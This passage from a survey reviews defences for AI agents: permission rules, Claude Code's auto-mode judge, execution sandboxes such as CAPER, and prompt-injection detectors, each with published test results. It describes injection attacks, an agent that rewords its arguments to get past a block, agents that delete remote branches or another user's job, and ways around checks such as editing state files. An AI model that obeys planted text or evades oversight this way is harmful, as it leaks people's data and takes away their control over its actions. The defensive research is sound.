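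Most of this improvement came from changing tool results. In the runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, blocking calls, narrowing queries and filtering out whole records raised the share of runs without a harmful outcome only from 38% to 47%. The share reached 100% once the system also removed or masked sensitive details in the remaining records and restricted which fields the agent could change, so a check that only allows or blocks calls would have done much worse.

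The drop in completed tasks is partly deliberate. Of the 71 tasks, 12 asked for something that the rules were meant to block or hold for approval, and these all counted as unfinished. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often such rules would obstruct ordinary work.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks of injected instructions. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, messaging and office assistants, and ASB covers ten other kinds of agent. To imitate a careless user, they approved every expansion automatically. The results in the table therefore depend on how well the model wrote the rules, without the solver's guarantee. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone, which the model wrote before the agent read any outside content, cut the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

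On ASB, most of the remaining attacks used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of the tools the task needed. Rules written by a person who knew which tools to trust stopped all of them. Every model tested completed as many tasks with Progent as without it, or nearly as many, though many AgentDojo requests are precise about the goal, which makes the rules easier to write.

Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks on the rule-writing model, and these raised the success rate only slightly. There is little independent evidence. Toyoda and colleagues found only one published study in which attackers adapted their methods to a check of this kind. That study used a single attack template against Progent, and the defence held.

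The averages for MetaPermit hide a large difference between kinds of task. Ma and colleagues combined AgentDojo with AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of open-ended shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. In AgentDyn, the agent sometimes needs to follow useful instructions that it finds along the way. Grouping their results by benchmark gives these completion rates under attack, without and with MetaPermit:

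| Model | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---:|---:|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 72.0% → 69.4% | 47.2% → 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.7% → 71.2% | 58.5% → 14.5% |

On AgentDojo, the Qwen agent completed more tasks with MetaPermit, probably because attacks had been diverting it from its work. On AgentDyn, it failed three-quarters of the tasks it could complete without MetaPermit. The shop's refunds are more like AgentDojo's tasks, so the shop might lose few of them. An operator with a research assistant or a shopping agent should expect to lose many more tasks.

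MetaPermit protected well against attacks in these tests. In the few MiniMax runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks, the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning, and no harmful call ran. Ma and colleagues also gave the model 95 harmful calls directly, with planted text that disclosed the rules and told the model which answers to give. The text often changed the risk rating, but none of the calls passed. With a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the benchmark still counted 1.5% of attacks as successful.

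Verdicts still varied under the fixed rules because the model's answers varied. When Ma and colleagues repeated 50 checks 20 times each, MetaPermit gave the same verdict every time for 42% of them. A model that gave the verdict directly was this consistent on 32%. An operator who runs the same call twice may therefore see it pass once and fail once, although the audit record would show which answer had changed.

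The feedback an agent gets after a block may also affect how many tasks it finishes. In 70 runs chosen because MetaPermit had blocked something, the agent finished 42 tasks when given the reason, 37 when given a bare refusal and 35 when given nothing. These differences are small for a sample of that size. Millstone and colleagues return only a generic failure message, which reveals less about the policy to an attacker steering the agent.

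The evidence for AGATE is weaker. Zhang and colleagues picked 12 scenarios involving business tools such as refunds and messaging. The agent made the call in question in all 12 scenarios on the platform where AGATE could only record calls, and in two on the platform where AGATE could block them. However, only the first platform received an instruction containing the scenario's content, so the blocking may explain little of the difference.

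One of those two calls shows how the data check can fail. AGATE refused a request to delete emails because the arguments matched text from an untrusted source. The agent then reworded the arguments, and the deletion request went through. The team had designed a step to decode disguised text before matching, but its records do not show that the step was active in the tests. AGATE also refused at least one call in six of 11 ordinary file-processing scenarios, usually because the agent was legitimately reusing text it had read. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of those tasks failed as a result.

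### What fixed rules miss

A call can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. A dishonest customer could falsely report a cracked lamp and collect a refund of up to £100, because the shop's policy cannot confirm the damage. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent similarly cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. For example, if a user asks an agent to choose a hotel, planted text could steer it towards the attacker's hotel, and the booking would look like any other.

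Rules that check one call at a time also miss harm that builds up over several calls. Three £45 refunds for the same lamp would each pass the shop's policy. To stop the second refund, the check needs a record of earlier calls and a limit on the total. AGATE supports such limits for each approval, but it does not combine totals across separate approvals.

Information can leak similarly through a series of permitted queries. In one of Millstone and colleagues' tests, the rules hid customers' email addresses from the agent but still let it search by address and count the matches. The agent narrowed down the hidden values with increasingly specific searches. In four other runs, out of 1,065 with the full system, the agent correctly guessed a hidden address from the person's name and the company's usual format. No rule about a single call covers these cases well, because banning all searches on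 hidden fields would also block legitimate ones.

Deny by default gives good protection against tools that nobody thought about, but it also blocks useful work that the rules don't yet cover. If a customer asks for a replacement lamp instead of a refund, the shop's assistant can't order one until someone adds a tool and a rule for it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that permissions estimated for a task can be too narrow or too broad, and that agents often pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. It suggests that part of the problem is timing, because an agent that plans without information about privileges only encounters the limits when a call fails. An agent that could consider the required privilege while planning might choose a call that the rules allow.

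### How users loosen the rules

Users can loosen strict rules that interrupt their work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user before it runs a shell command, but users who tire of the questions can write an allow-rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had created such a rule by June 2026, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

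Many of these rules allow almost anything. According to Anthropic, 5% of users have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have one that allows any command that starts a programming language such as Python. The second kind gives nearly the same freedom, because a Python program can delete files, send data and start other programs. Anthropic does not say whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had created a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, which seems the more natural reading, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; otherwise, about half did.

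Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks skipped.

These developers work on their own machines, whereas a shop can prevent its support staff from editing the policy. But whoever maintains the policy would face the same pressure. If the £100 limit blocks several legitimate refunds a day, someone will probably ask for a higher limit, which will then also apply to mistaken and fraudulent refunds.

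An operator can limit the damage by ignoring the broadest exceptions. When Claude Code runs in auto mode, where a model checks the agent's actions in place of the user, it ignores any allow-rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Narrower rules still apply, and the broad ones take effect again when the user leaves auto mode.

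## Judging tool calls with a model or a person

One incident in Anthropic's log, the deletion of remote branches, began when a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code. A developer usually keeps some on their own machine and shares others through a server. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. Anthropic points out that the user may have meant only the local branches.

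No rule about the delete command could determine what the user meant, because the same command would have been correct if the user had asked to delete the old branches on the server. A rule could block every deletion on the server, but it would also block the ones users wanted. In another case from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to a colleague.

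Calls like these need a judge, either a person or a language model, to compare the proposed action with the request. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026 and has since made the default for interactive sessions, uses a model.

### How an action passes through auto mode

Most actions never reach the judge. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, block it or have Claude Code ask the user. It then allows nearly all read-only actions, such as searching files. It also allows edits to files inside the project, except in some protected locations, because developers can review and undo those edits with version control.

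Nearly everything else goes to the judge, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. The judge is a cascade of two checks, and the second, which takes more compute, runs only on actions the first one flags. The first check outputs a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. For the second, the same model receives the same input with a new final instruction to reason carefully before it decides. Because only the final instruction changes, the system can reuse most of the computation from the first check.

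The judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. If the judge returns no usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

After a block, the agent receives a refusal with a reason instead of the tool's result. It is instructed to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. A false positive therefore usually leads to one retry and does not end the session. In the branch example, the agent might delete only the local branches or ask which ones the user meant.

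After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. These limits help stop an agent that keeps pushing towards the same outcome, but they are weaker when no user is present. In March, Claude Code would end any unattended run that reached a limit. Now it only blocks the action, so the agent can keep working and proposing variations, each of which gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

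### What counts as permission

The judge is instructed by its prompt to assess what an action would do, however the command is worded. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge should assess the script's contents. The judge checks the action against a list of forbidden categories, such as destroying data or switching off logging, and then considers whether an exception or the user's own words permit it.

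Anthropic now divides the forbidden categories into hard and soft blocks. No request can override a hard block, and the built-in one covers sending private data to outsiders. A user can clear a soft block, but only by describing the exact action. For example, asking Claude to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the branch's shared history, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not. An approval normally covers only one action.

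Users can also add restrictions during a session. If a user writes "don't push", the judge should block any attempt to send code to the server until the user lifts the restriction. But the judge finds the restriction by rereading the conversation each time, so the restriction can be lost if Claude Code drops that message when shortening a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

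### What the judge receives

The judge mainly receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and tool results. Anthropic has since given the judge the project's file of standing instructions and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, a summary of what the command might destroy.

The judge does not receive the agent's prose because the agent could use it to argue for a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved the action. It does not receive tool results because injected instructions usually arrive through them. In the shop, the judge would receive the request to summarise ticket 4417 and refund the order if it qualifies, followed by a proposed email of customer records to an outside address. Nothing in the request calls for that email, so the judge should block it. The planted paragraph cannot affect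 its decision because the judge never receives it.

The same design makes some mistakes hard to catch. If the agent proposes a £120 refund for one cracked lamp, the judge receives the amount but neither the ticket nor the order, so it can't check the refund against the lamp's £45 price. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the judge can't check whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this weakness in exchange for resistance to injection.

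Anthropic also varied how much information the judge received. Including the agent's prose and the tool results made the judge worse at catching overeager actions, possibly because the agent's framing influenced its decisions. A judge that received only the tool calls had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The agent still has to read the tool results, so auto mode adds a separate probe that scans them first. If a web page or file seems to contain an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe adds a warning before passing the text to the agent. To succeed, an injection must redirect the agent despite any warning and produce a tool call that the judge classifies as safe and consistent with the user's request.

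Agents can also delegate work to other agents, which creates another gap. The second agent receives its task as if a user had written it, so everything it does can look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task before delegation, while it is still clear that the first agent chose it. It then checks each action the second agent takes and reviews the full history at the end. It can block a bad task at the start, but if the final review finds a problem, auto mode only adds a warning to the results.

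### What the second stage gains and loses

In March, Anthropic published a 0.4% false positive rate and a 17% miss rate for the whole cascade. It also measured the fast filter alone, and tested both the filter and the cascade on 1,000 generated attempts to leak data.

| Stage | Ordinary calls blocked (10,000) | Overeager actions missed (52) | Generated leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
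| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The filter alone would have stopped about one ordinary call in 12, which would make long tasks tedious. The reasoning stage released about 810 of the 850 calls that the filter had wrongly flagged. But it receives only flagged calls, so it can't catch harmful ones that the filter allowed. It also released about 39 of the generated leaks and five or six of the overeager actions, so the lower false positive rate came with more misses.

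The range of roughly 9% to 30% around the 17% comes from the Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating a proportion from a small sample:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 9/52, n is 52, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The exact limits are 9.4% and 29.7%. The formula assumes that the 52 cases are typical, but they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

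In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the judge treated this as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Approval fatigue

People who are asked to approve many similar tool calls stop reading the requests carefully, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in Anthropic's figures from March and 97% in those from August. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may pay more attention when asked about a whole piece of work, or plans may need changes more often.

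Anthropic tested this in a study that it published in August 2026, with 1,053 paid professional testers. Each tester worked on coding tasks and answered permission prompts along the way. At one point the software replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts imply the following breakdown:

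| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own code and had no files or customers to lose, so a developer about to change a real database might be more careful. But someone who has clicked through prompts every day for a year might be less careful than a tester on a single job. The study also measured only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. A fair comparison needs a false positive rate too, which the study did not measure for the testers.

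Simon Willison (2026) accepts on his weblog that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on injected instructions.

Evidence from real sessions agrees with the study but is less clear. Anthropic reviewed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. It looked for actions that the user had not explicitly requested and that caused harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

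### Injected attacks and ambiguous requests

Tests of auto mode by outside researchers have produced very different results, depending on what they tested. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to try 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test mostly measured the models' own resistance rather than the judge's effectiveness.

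The results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, give a better idea of what a judge can add. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer, although the two modes may differ in other ways. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and the attackers did not adapt them to the newer models. The security researcher Johann Rehberger later got an attack through Claude Code's auto mode. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports his paraphrase of Anthropic's reply that the judge is a best-effort check and not a security guarantee.

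A pilot with the safety company Apollo Research tested the judge more directly by inserting dangerous actions into records of real coding sessions. The judge missed 12% of them. After Anthropic gave it more information, such as whether a code repository was public, the miss rate fell to 7%. The judge also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a set that Anthropic had never received, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had worked from.

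The judge did much worse on vague requests from ordinary users. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something while working on these prompts. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

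Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which skip the judge. In tasks to clean up old files, the miss rate reached 92.9%. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state, which had much the same effect but avoided the check. Among the 160 actions the judge did assess, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

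Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to different workloads. They made every prompt in their test ambiguous on purpose, but most real requests probably aren't ambiguous. The test also dates from April, before Anthropic's later changes, so the judge may do better now, but it still doesn't check most edits inside the project.

Tests like this need a way to decide what a vague request permits. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a benchmark for agents that maintain software systems, uses public records such as incident reports and tool documentation to set the limits for each of its 69 tasks. A program then checks whether the agent stayed on the intended target. This makes the scoring consistent, but a particular user might have set different limits.

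### Rules and judges on the same actions

Auto mode applies rules first and a judge second, but its published results don't separate their effects. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) compares the two directly. It distinguishes threats that contain recognisable text, such as a command to erase a whole disk, from threats that look the same as legitimate work. For example, an engineer fixing a fault and a thief might use the same command to read a stored password.

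The main test used 189 realistic actions that Yang had built independently of the rules. A second person labelled them without seeing the original labels. Each system had to choose between allow, warn, block and review.

| System | Correct verdicts | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 170 general rules | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| The same rules plus extra cloud rules | 56.1% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
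| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

Yang wrote the extra rules to test whether the first set had been too short. Accuracy rose from 40% to 70% on cloud credentials but stayed at 29% on database actions and 50% on software packages. Opus scored 86% and 80% on those last two categories. Yang concludes that more rules cannot solve the problem, because any rule that matches the harmful action also matches its harmless counterpart.

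The results support a narrower claim, because Yang classes network traffic and automated build systems as threats that depend on intent, yet the extra rules improved results for both by 12 or 13 points. Yang's rules also match only what the action contains. A rule that looks up outside information, like the shop's email rule, can distinguish a harmless email from a leak even when the messages are identical. Without such information, neither a rule nor a judge can tell identical commands apart.

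Rules did better on familiar actions. On 630 actions from an earlier benchmark, scored after Yang had updated the rules, they gave the correct verdict 95.4% of the time, compared with 91.0% for the best judge. GPT-5.5 flagged 19.7% of the harmless actions.

The best result on those 630 actions came from combining the rules with a judge. The rules gave the first verdict, and the judge could change it only to make it stricter, and only when its stated confidence passed a threshold. With Sonnet as the judge, accuracy rose to 98.3% and the miss rate fell from 6.1% to 0.9%, with no increase in false positives. Yang's earlier system had no confidence threshold. It consulted a judge on every action that the rules had not blocked and took the stricter verdict, which raised false positives from 2.3% to 9.0%.

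On the 189 unfamiliar actions, however, the combination was right only about 78% of the time, less often than Opus alone, because it kept the rules' false positives. An operator whose tools change often may therefore do better to rely mainly on the judge.

Reusing stored verdicts to save money did not work for actions whose verdict depends on intent. When the system copied the verdict from the most similar earlier action, it was right about 58% of the time, close to guessing, because the most similar action often had the opposite verdict. Earlier cases were more useful as background for a fresh judgement. When the system stored only cases on which two judges agreed, accuracy on 98 hard actions rose from 70% to 84%.

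Yang also designed the system being evaluated, and the 189 actions average only about 24 for each of the eight categories. The large gap between rules and judges is convincing, but differences of a few points between the judges are too small to be convincing.

### Running the command before approving it

A command can be dangerous even when both it and the user's request look safe. For example, a user asks an agent to remove old build files and rebuild a project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. This is the usual command for the job, but a file in the project defines what `clean` does. It might delete the build folder in one project, and the source code and its entire history in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce CAPER, a system that runs each command first and judges it by its effects.

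CAPER takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, then runs the command there with the network disconnected. It records what the command does but withholds the output from the agent. It then compiles a short report from this record, listing changed files, attempted connections and any passwords or keys the command read. A model compares the report with the user's task. If the model allows the command, CAPER keeps the changes and releases the output. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

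Wu and colleagues used two tests. The first, SABER, contains 682 coding tasks in which the obvious approach can cause harm. The second uses 102 tools that look ordinary but cause damage. Each task in the second test also has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe version is always a mistake.

| Approval system | Harm on SABER | Harm from hidden damage | Safe twins blocked |
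|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER in the researchers' own agent program | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The researchers ran auto mode with a GLM model as the agent and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the judge, so the result does not measure the product as Anthropic ships it. The comparison is still a fair test of approval by effects because CAPER inside Claude Code used the same two models.

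A stricter judge could not have achieved the same result. Without the report, CAPER's own judge cut harm from hidden damage to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model predicted the effects from whatever code it could read, harm fell to 3.9%, but the judge still blocked 61.8% of the twins. The judge could tell most of the dangerous tools from the safe ones only when it had the observed effects.

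CAPER still reduced the share of SABER tasks that the agent completed without harm, from 57.4% with no approval system to 48.6%. The judge took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, about the same as without the report, and the snapshot and recording added roughly half a second to an allowed command.

CAPER's judge also receives more information than auto mode's judge, including shortened tool results. Text planted in those results can therefore reach it, although it is instructed to treat them as evidence and not to follow anything they contain. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this, or write a program that does nothing harmful until it leaves the test environment. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER.

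The method also depends on being able to undo the command. CAPER can restore a deleted file, but it cannot recall an email or reverse a refund that has reached a customer's bank, so it disconnects the network. A trial run in the shop would show that the assistant was trying to contact the payment company, but not whether the customer deserved the money.

For actions like these, the shop may have to hold the call and ask a person, as Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes to live systems. The tester study is a reason to ask rarely. The shop could let small refunds through under its rules and send only the larger ones to a supervisor, along with the ticket, the price of the damaged item and the proposed amount. The supervisor could then notice a £120 refund for a £45 lamp, which they would probably miss if they saw only the tool call.

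## Scanning for injected instructions

The shop's rules would block the planted email, and a good judge probably would too. But both checks act after the model has processed the planted paragraph. *SPILLWAY* (2026) points out that by then the attacker may have diverted the model from the user's task, so the refund might never happen even though the email was blocked. An injection detector tries to catch the paragraph before the handler adds it to the model's context, the text the model receives at each step.

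### What to scan and when

A handler can scan the user's message, retrieved documents, web pages, tool results and tool descriptions. In the shop, the most important scan comes after `read_ticket` returns and before the handler sends the ticket to the model.

Planted text usually stays in the context until the task ends, so the model processes it again before every new call. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on an agent with no defence. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the planted text arrived in the first result, 15.4% when it arrived in the second and never when it arrived in the fourth.

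Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because the model receives them before any tool runs. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a tool's description contained instructions for agents to read the user's cloud credentials and include them in the call. In *CLAWGUARD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models without added defences. Attacks in web pages and local files failed at least 92.8% of the time, but attacks through tool descriptions failed only 62.1% of the time on one benchmark and 75.9% on another.

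The models did worst with skill files, which contain reusable instructions for a type of task. Attacks in these files failed only 56.7% of the time, perhaps because an extra instruction doesn't look suspicious in a file made of instructions. Zhao and colleagues have a language model check each skill before its first use and again only if the file changes. Tool results need a scan every time because they can include new tickets, which anyone can submit.

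### How detectors decide

The simplest detectors match patterns. They first normalise the text, for example by decoding it or replacing unusual characters with standard ones, then search it for suspicious phrases. The rules in *SPILLWAY* replace forged labels that imitate the start of a user or system message, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's bank account has changed. These rules take little compute because they need no model.

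Pattern matching typically misses attacks in new wording. One rule in *SPILLWAY*, for example, matches the template that a benchmark wraps around its attacks. Rules can also remove useful text. If a supplier really had changed banks, a rule would delete the new account number from the invoice.

Normalising can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. The small guard that Oblakov and colleagues built, which has no normaliser, wrongly flagged 1.6% of ordinary harmless requests but 26.2% of harmless requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout.

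PIGuard and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 are trained classifiers that, like guard models, score a passage against a threshold. They are much smaller than most guard models, so scanning every tool result takes little compute. As with jailbreak detectors, their scores often depend more on a passage's form than on its meaning. Many also process only the first 512 tokens, so a planted paragraph near the end of a long web page may go unscored. Meta's instructions address this by having users split long text into segments and take the highest score.

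A general language model can also scan for injected instructions. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, gave two small models the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. As with a guard model, the score came from the probabilities of the two answers. The wording of the question limits what such a judge can find. Liu asked about actions, and one of the judges caught 61% of a group of attacks on coding tasks but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered, for instance by reversing the text.

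Some detectors also locate the suspicious passage so that the handler can cut it out. The method in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) measures how far each sentence agrees with the user's instruction and how far it contradicts it. It then compares each measure with the average for the document:

suspicion = z(contradiction) − z(agreement)

Here z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. The algorithm starts by cutting the most suspicious sentences, then extends the cut to neighbours that also agree poorly with the instruction. If no sentence passes the threshold, it cuts the most suspicious one. A handler that ran it on every document would therefore remove text from clean documents too.

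Finding exactly where injected text starts and ends is difficult. *CodeSentinel* (2026) removes planted text only from the copy of the source code that the model receives, so a wrong cut doesn't damage the project. Its F1 score for locating the text, which penalizes both missed passages and wrong cuts, averaged 0.80 out of 1 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 across six types of attack. The detector in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) scans everything but lets the operator choose whether to cut.

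### Why harmless instructions cause trouble

Harmless documents often contain instructions, and whether an agent should follow one depends on what the user asked for. Suppose an employee asks a shop's AI agent to reset a card reader by following the manual, which says to delete the saved settings and restart the device. Deleting the settings is then part of the task. If the employee had only asked which cable the reader uses, the agent would have no reason to delete anything. The manual is the same in both cases, so a detector that receives only the manual can't distinguish between them.

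A pattern matcher will flag a security article that quotes an attack telling the model to ignore its instructions, because the quotation contains the words the rule describes. A judge might distinguish reporting an attack from making one. But a detector can't safely ignore all quoted text, because an attacker could put a real attack in quotation marks.

The paragraph in ticket 4417 is easier to detect because it addresses AI assistants directly, and nothing in the request calls for sending customer records to an outsider. A subtler attacker could write that the shop now refunds the whole order when one item arrives damaged. That sentence contains no instruction, doesn't mention AI, and is about refunds, as the request is. Many detectors would probably let it through, and the model might then refund the full £120 order instead of the £45 for the lamp.

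*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories instead of the usual two: text with an instruction meant to override the user's task, text with an instruction that fits the task, and text with no relevant instruction. In the paper's example, a writing assistant calls a grammar tool, which returns "use active voice for clarity." A detector that treats every instruction as an attack would block this useful advice.

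Their detector uses attention scores, which measure how strongly a model connects one token with another as it processes text. For a tool result of m tokens and a request of n tokens, the simpler version averages the scores over all pairs:

average = (1 / mn) × Σᵢ Σⱼ a(i, j)

Here a(i, j) is the list of attention scores between token i of the result and token j of the request, with one score for each head in each layer. A small classifier then assigns a category based on the averaged list. Instructions meant to override the task tended to have weaker connections to the request. A version that processes each pair before averaging did better. Separating the two harmless categories also improved detection of the hostile one, because helpful and hostile instructions can use similar words. But the method needs the model's internal scores, which operators using a closed model through its provider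 usually can't get.

MAS-Guard takes the task into account without using internal scores. Kachuee and colleagues use separate checks for user messages and tool results, because instructions are normal in a user message but suspicious in a tool result. The check on a user message receives only that message and looks for attempts to override the assistant's instructions, extract hidden ones or weaken its safety rules. The check on a tool result also receives the user's latest message, and determines whether instructions in the result are directed at the assistant or are merely part of the source material. Both checks allow uncertain cases.

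Adding these two scanners and a third check for actions the user did not want cut attack success across six benchmarks from 27.1% to 7.8% for an agent running GPT-5.6-Terra. The test doesn't show how much the scanners contributed on their own. Attack success fell from 34.5% to zero on a benchmark where attackers planted puzzles in retrieved documents to waste the model's computation. It barely changed on another, where a compromised agent passes instructions to other agents. Those messages are neither user input nor tool results, so the scanners had little chance to catch them.

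### PIGuard and over-flagging

*InjecGuard* (2024) describes how detectors learn shortcuts. A detector from ProtectAI gave so much weight to the word "ignore" that it flagged a harmless sentence containing it. To measure this problem, the paper introduces NotInject, a set of harmless sentences that contain words common in attacks. It also presents a detector, now called PIGuard, that is intended to avoid the problem.

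*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) examines a sample of a different detector's false positives on NotInject. Of these, 30% were technical instructions, like the manual, and 26% were discussions of security or software platforms, like the security article. Another 20% came from words with more than one meaning, and 16% from creative or role-play prompts.

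In tests by Waibl and colleagues on short typed prompts, PIGuard detected 92.1% of injections and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts. Other detectors also score well on prompts like these. Oblakov and colleagues' guard caught 88% of a set of English injections and 99.9% of a Russian translation, although at least 27% of the Russian prompts overlapped with the guard's training data. Wrongly flagging harmless prompts is harder to fix when the prompts weren't written with detectors in mind. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found no earlier work that had solved this problem for harmless security-related prompts from public collections.

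### Tests on tool results

Tool results look very different from typed prompts. They are often lists of records or brief confirmations, with field names and punctuation that may never have appeared in a detector's training data. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks an agent to change a password and pay a bill, and the tool returns a confirmation that the password was updated. Liu found that PIGuard gave this confirmation the highest possible injection score.

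Liu collected tool results that were certain to be harmless by running the correct tool calls for each benchmark task without a language model or an attacker. The runs produced 339 results from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the calls again and labelled every changed result as injected. In τ-bench, the attacks went into product names, which a seller on a marketplace might control.

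The table shows results for six of the 15 detectors and one of the two judges. The first two columns use each detector's normal threshold. For the last three, Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless items in that test. BIPIA, the third benchmark, has attacks planted in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
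|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | Not reported | Not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

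A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its results. The average AgentDojo task has three or four results, so even a moderate false positive rate can block most of an agent's tasks.

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but almost useless on AgentDojo at the same false positive rate. Liu attributes this to the form of its training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA items, though not the attacks used in the test. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and this didn't help. It caught 52.1% of the results containing those attacks and 55.8% of the results containing the other nine. Horizon-Labs had trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions. It did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in its training data.

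A detector's false positive rate carried over between the two agent benchmarks much better than its detection rate did. The shop could therefore learn more from a trial on its own tickets than from a published detection score, as it could with content guards.

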